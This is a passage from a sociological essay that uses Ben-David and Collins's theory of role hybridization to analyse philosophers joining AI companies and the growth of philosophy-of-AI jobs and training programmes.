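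However, this disagreement is about concepts, and a researcher can face it in his own thinking without changing jobs. The nearest parallels from the nineteenth century are Helmholtz and Donders, who did their timing experiments as physiologists. For now, the machine-learning side looks like idea hybridization. That could change, because the definition depends on whether a line of successors appears, and most of this work is only a year or two old.

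University philosophers who add AI to their research fit the theory better. They resemble Stumpf and Ebbinghaus, who stayed in philosophy and borrowed from a more respected science. A commenter called "adjunct US", responding to Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* on Daily Nous, advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and return to their own interests once they had a post. Ross and Ash similarly suspected that young German philosophers took up experiments to gain an advantage over their rivals. But the job advertisements are mainly for philosophy about AI, which philosophers can write with the methods they already have, whereas Ebbinghaus had to learn new ones.

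### Philosophers who move to AI companies

Philosophers who join AI companies move in the opposite direction from Wundt, towards the richer and probably more respected field. The entries in this table are judgments from the evidence above and in earlier sections:

| | Wundt in 1874 | Machine-learning researchers who study philosophical questions | Philosophers who join AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
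| Did they leave their old post? | Yes | Usually not | Some did, others kept a university post |
| Was the old field harder to get a post in? | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably, for those without a permanent post |
| Did the old field rank higher among scientists? | Yes | Probably | No |
| What should follow on the theory? | A new role | Idea hybridization at most | They take on the habits of their new colleagues |

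The last entry is an inference, since Ben-David and Collins said little about people who move up. In their account, a newcomer keeps his old identity because it carries more prestige. A philosopher among engineers has no such reason to remain a philosopher, so we would expect him to try to become an engineer.

Some of these researchers have moved toward machine learning. Owain Evans now runs experiments on language models, and *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* concedes that putting one of his ideas into machine-learning terms may have helped him do interesting research. Others have kept their old identity. When DeepMind recruited Henry Shevlin in April 2026, he announced in a post quoted by TechNews (2026) that his actual title was "Philosopher" and that he would keep teaching part-time at Cambridge. Harvey Lederman is joining Anthropic to work on alignment and on Claude's character,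 and Daily Nous reports that he will continue to teach at New York University.

These examples count against the prediction, but people who still call themselves philosophers are easier to find than people who have stopped. Someone who earned a doctorate in philosophy and became an ordinary programmer is unlikely to appear on a list of philosophers in AI.

Blocked careers do not explain the best-known moves either. Ben Levinstein was an associate professor when he decided to leave Illinois for Anthropic. In Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), Leiter asked whether he was the first tenured philosopher to leave for an AI company, and a reader replied that Lisa Miracchi Titus had already left a tenured job for one at Meta. A shortage of permanent jobs could still matter a great deal for younger philosophers, who have less to give up.

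Shevlin's and Askell's jobs also show a gap between Ben-David and Collins's definition and their explanation. Both philosophers apply their old methods to a new subject, as the definition requires. If their posts last and others fill them, a hybrid role will have formed even though they moved up in standing. The simplest explanation would be that the companies wanted philosophical skills and paid for them, much as Harvard's medical school hired Folin because he was a chemist.

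### Can the role reproduce itself?

Ben-David and Collins's test looks for pupils, so a job title is not enough to pass it. For example, Cycorp, an older AI company, hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" for its decades-long attempt to write human common sense into a huge database of logical statements. Given that Snoopy is Charlie Brown's pet, the system could conclude that Charlie Brown has a pet. One former employee told Daily Nous readers that he had worked there for twenty years. Philosophers still work on such databases, but most departments never trained ontological engineers, and the title was used largely by one employer.

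More training exists this time. According to his CV (Shevlin 2026), Shevlin co-founded the UK's first master's programmes in AI ethics at Cambridge. The University of York offers a postgraduate course in the philosophy of AI and a doctoral programme in safe AI. A philosopher at Guelph in Canada told Daily Nous readers that his university had set up a master's degree in AI ethics explicitly to place graduates in jobs outside universities. One of his doctoral students now leads AI strategy and governance in the government of Newfoundland and Labrador.

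That student works in the field, but in a different kind of job from his teacher's. In the examples so far, the teachers are mostly university philosophers and the pupils work in companies or government, so they do not form a line like Wundt's. Such a line could begin with people like Shevlin and Lederman, who hold both kinds of post and teach students who might want the same combination. Both men took up their company posts in 2026, so it is too early to look for their pupils.

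Universities may establish the role first. Titles such as "Assistant Professor of Philosophy (AI)" already appear on PhilJobs, and in August 2026 Baylor University's *Assistant to Associate Professor, Tenure-Track* (2026) advertised a job in the ethics of technology and AI. A commenter on Lassiter's post, signing as Michel, thought that even a short boom would change the subject for a long time, because the people hired now will have to publish on AI and will train students who do the same. This is essentially Ben-David and Collins's argument about academic posts, but it describes a new specialty within philosophy. The editor of Daily Nous, introducing Lassiter's figures, likewise saw the new journals, prizes and research groups as a sign that philosophy of AI was catching up with established applied fields such as bioethics.

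Journals are a poor test of whether a new role exists on the machine-learning side. According to Transformer, most machine-learning researchers have given up on journals and post papers online without waiting for peer review, and safety researchers who expect very capable AI soon are reluctant to spend time even on writing papers. A lack of alignment journals would therefore reflect these habits more than the absence of a new role.

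Alignment is also short of people. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* summarizes an October 2025 talk in which Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said that the field was small, had few resources and needed new disciplines. He was speaking at a conference held as part of a project to attract experts from other subjects. Here an institution is openly recruiting newcomers, which a theory based on blocked careers does not account for.

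### Who should do this work?

So far there has been little "role purification", Kusch's term for the attempt to define a profession so that it excludes newcomers. Philosophers have produced nothing like the petition of 1913, and their complaints are mostly about jobs, competence and independence.

The complaint about jobs sounds most like the 1913 petition. Michel estimated "at a glance" that there were more AI jobs in 2026 than jobs in aesthetics over the previous ten years combined. Another reader of Lassiter's post said that specialists in every branch of philosophy now find AI in the job title, and compared AI to a Walmart that drives small shops out of business. Both objected to AI's share of the jobs, as many of the German signatories had objected to experimental psychology's, but neither claimed that the philosophy of AI was not philosophy.

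In Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026), Leiter said that over 20 per cent of job advertisements mention AI and predicted "a lot of weak appointments", since few philosophers have real expertise in the subject. Meyvis replied in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* (2026) that nobody has long experience with generative AI and that the subject needs philosophical work. This is a fair reply about the first few years, but a department might still give a permanent post to someone who has only just taken up the subject.

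Lassiter worries about nearly the opposite, that departments overlook people who already have relevant expertise. Philosophers of technology have written for decades about how machines shape people's lives, yet only about 14 per cent of the AI advertisements mention their field. He thinks this neglect will hold back future work.

Other critics accept that philosophers in companies are doing philosophy but doubt that they can do it freely. Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns of "ethics-washing", in which a company hires ethicists to improve its image. Moneywise quotes him alongside the bioethicist Daniel Fogal, who says that the best philosophy happens slowly and not in direct response to the market. Peter Godfrey-Smith told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who "probe the issues", though he had taught one of them, Shevlin. Oisín Keohane,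 a philosopher at the University of Dundee, takes a middle position in its *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026). He thinks that whether philosophy can make AI ethical is no longer a merely academic question, but that presenting philosophy as a guarantee overstates what it can do.

Some people doubt that there is much of a new career here. Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta, titled his article on the subject *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*. A doctoral student in AI ethics told Daily Nous readers that most of the company jobs he came across required hands-on programming, which his training had not covered.

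The nearest things to role purification on the engineering side are that requirement and the definition of technical safety work in the post *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, but neither is good evidence that engineers are trying to keep philosophers out. An employer may ask for programming because the job involves it. The post left room for some theory, though one reader objected that the definition should also include careful philosophy and suggested calling the narrower kind of work "prosaic" instead of "technical". The companies that employ those engineers are also still hiring philosophers.
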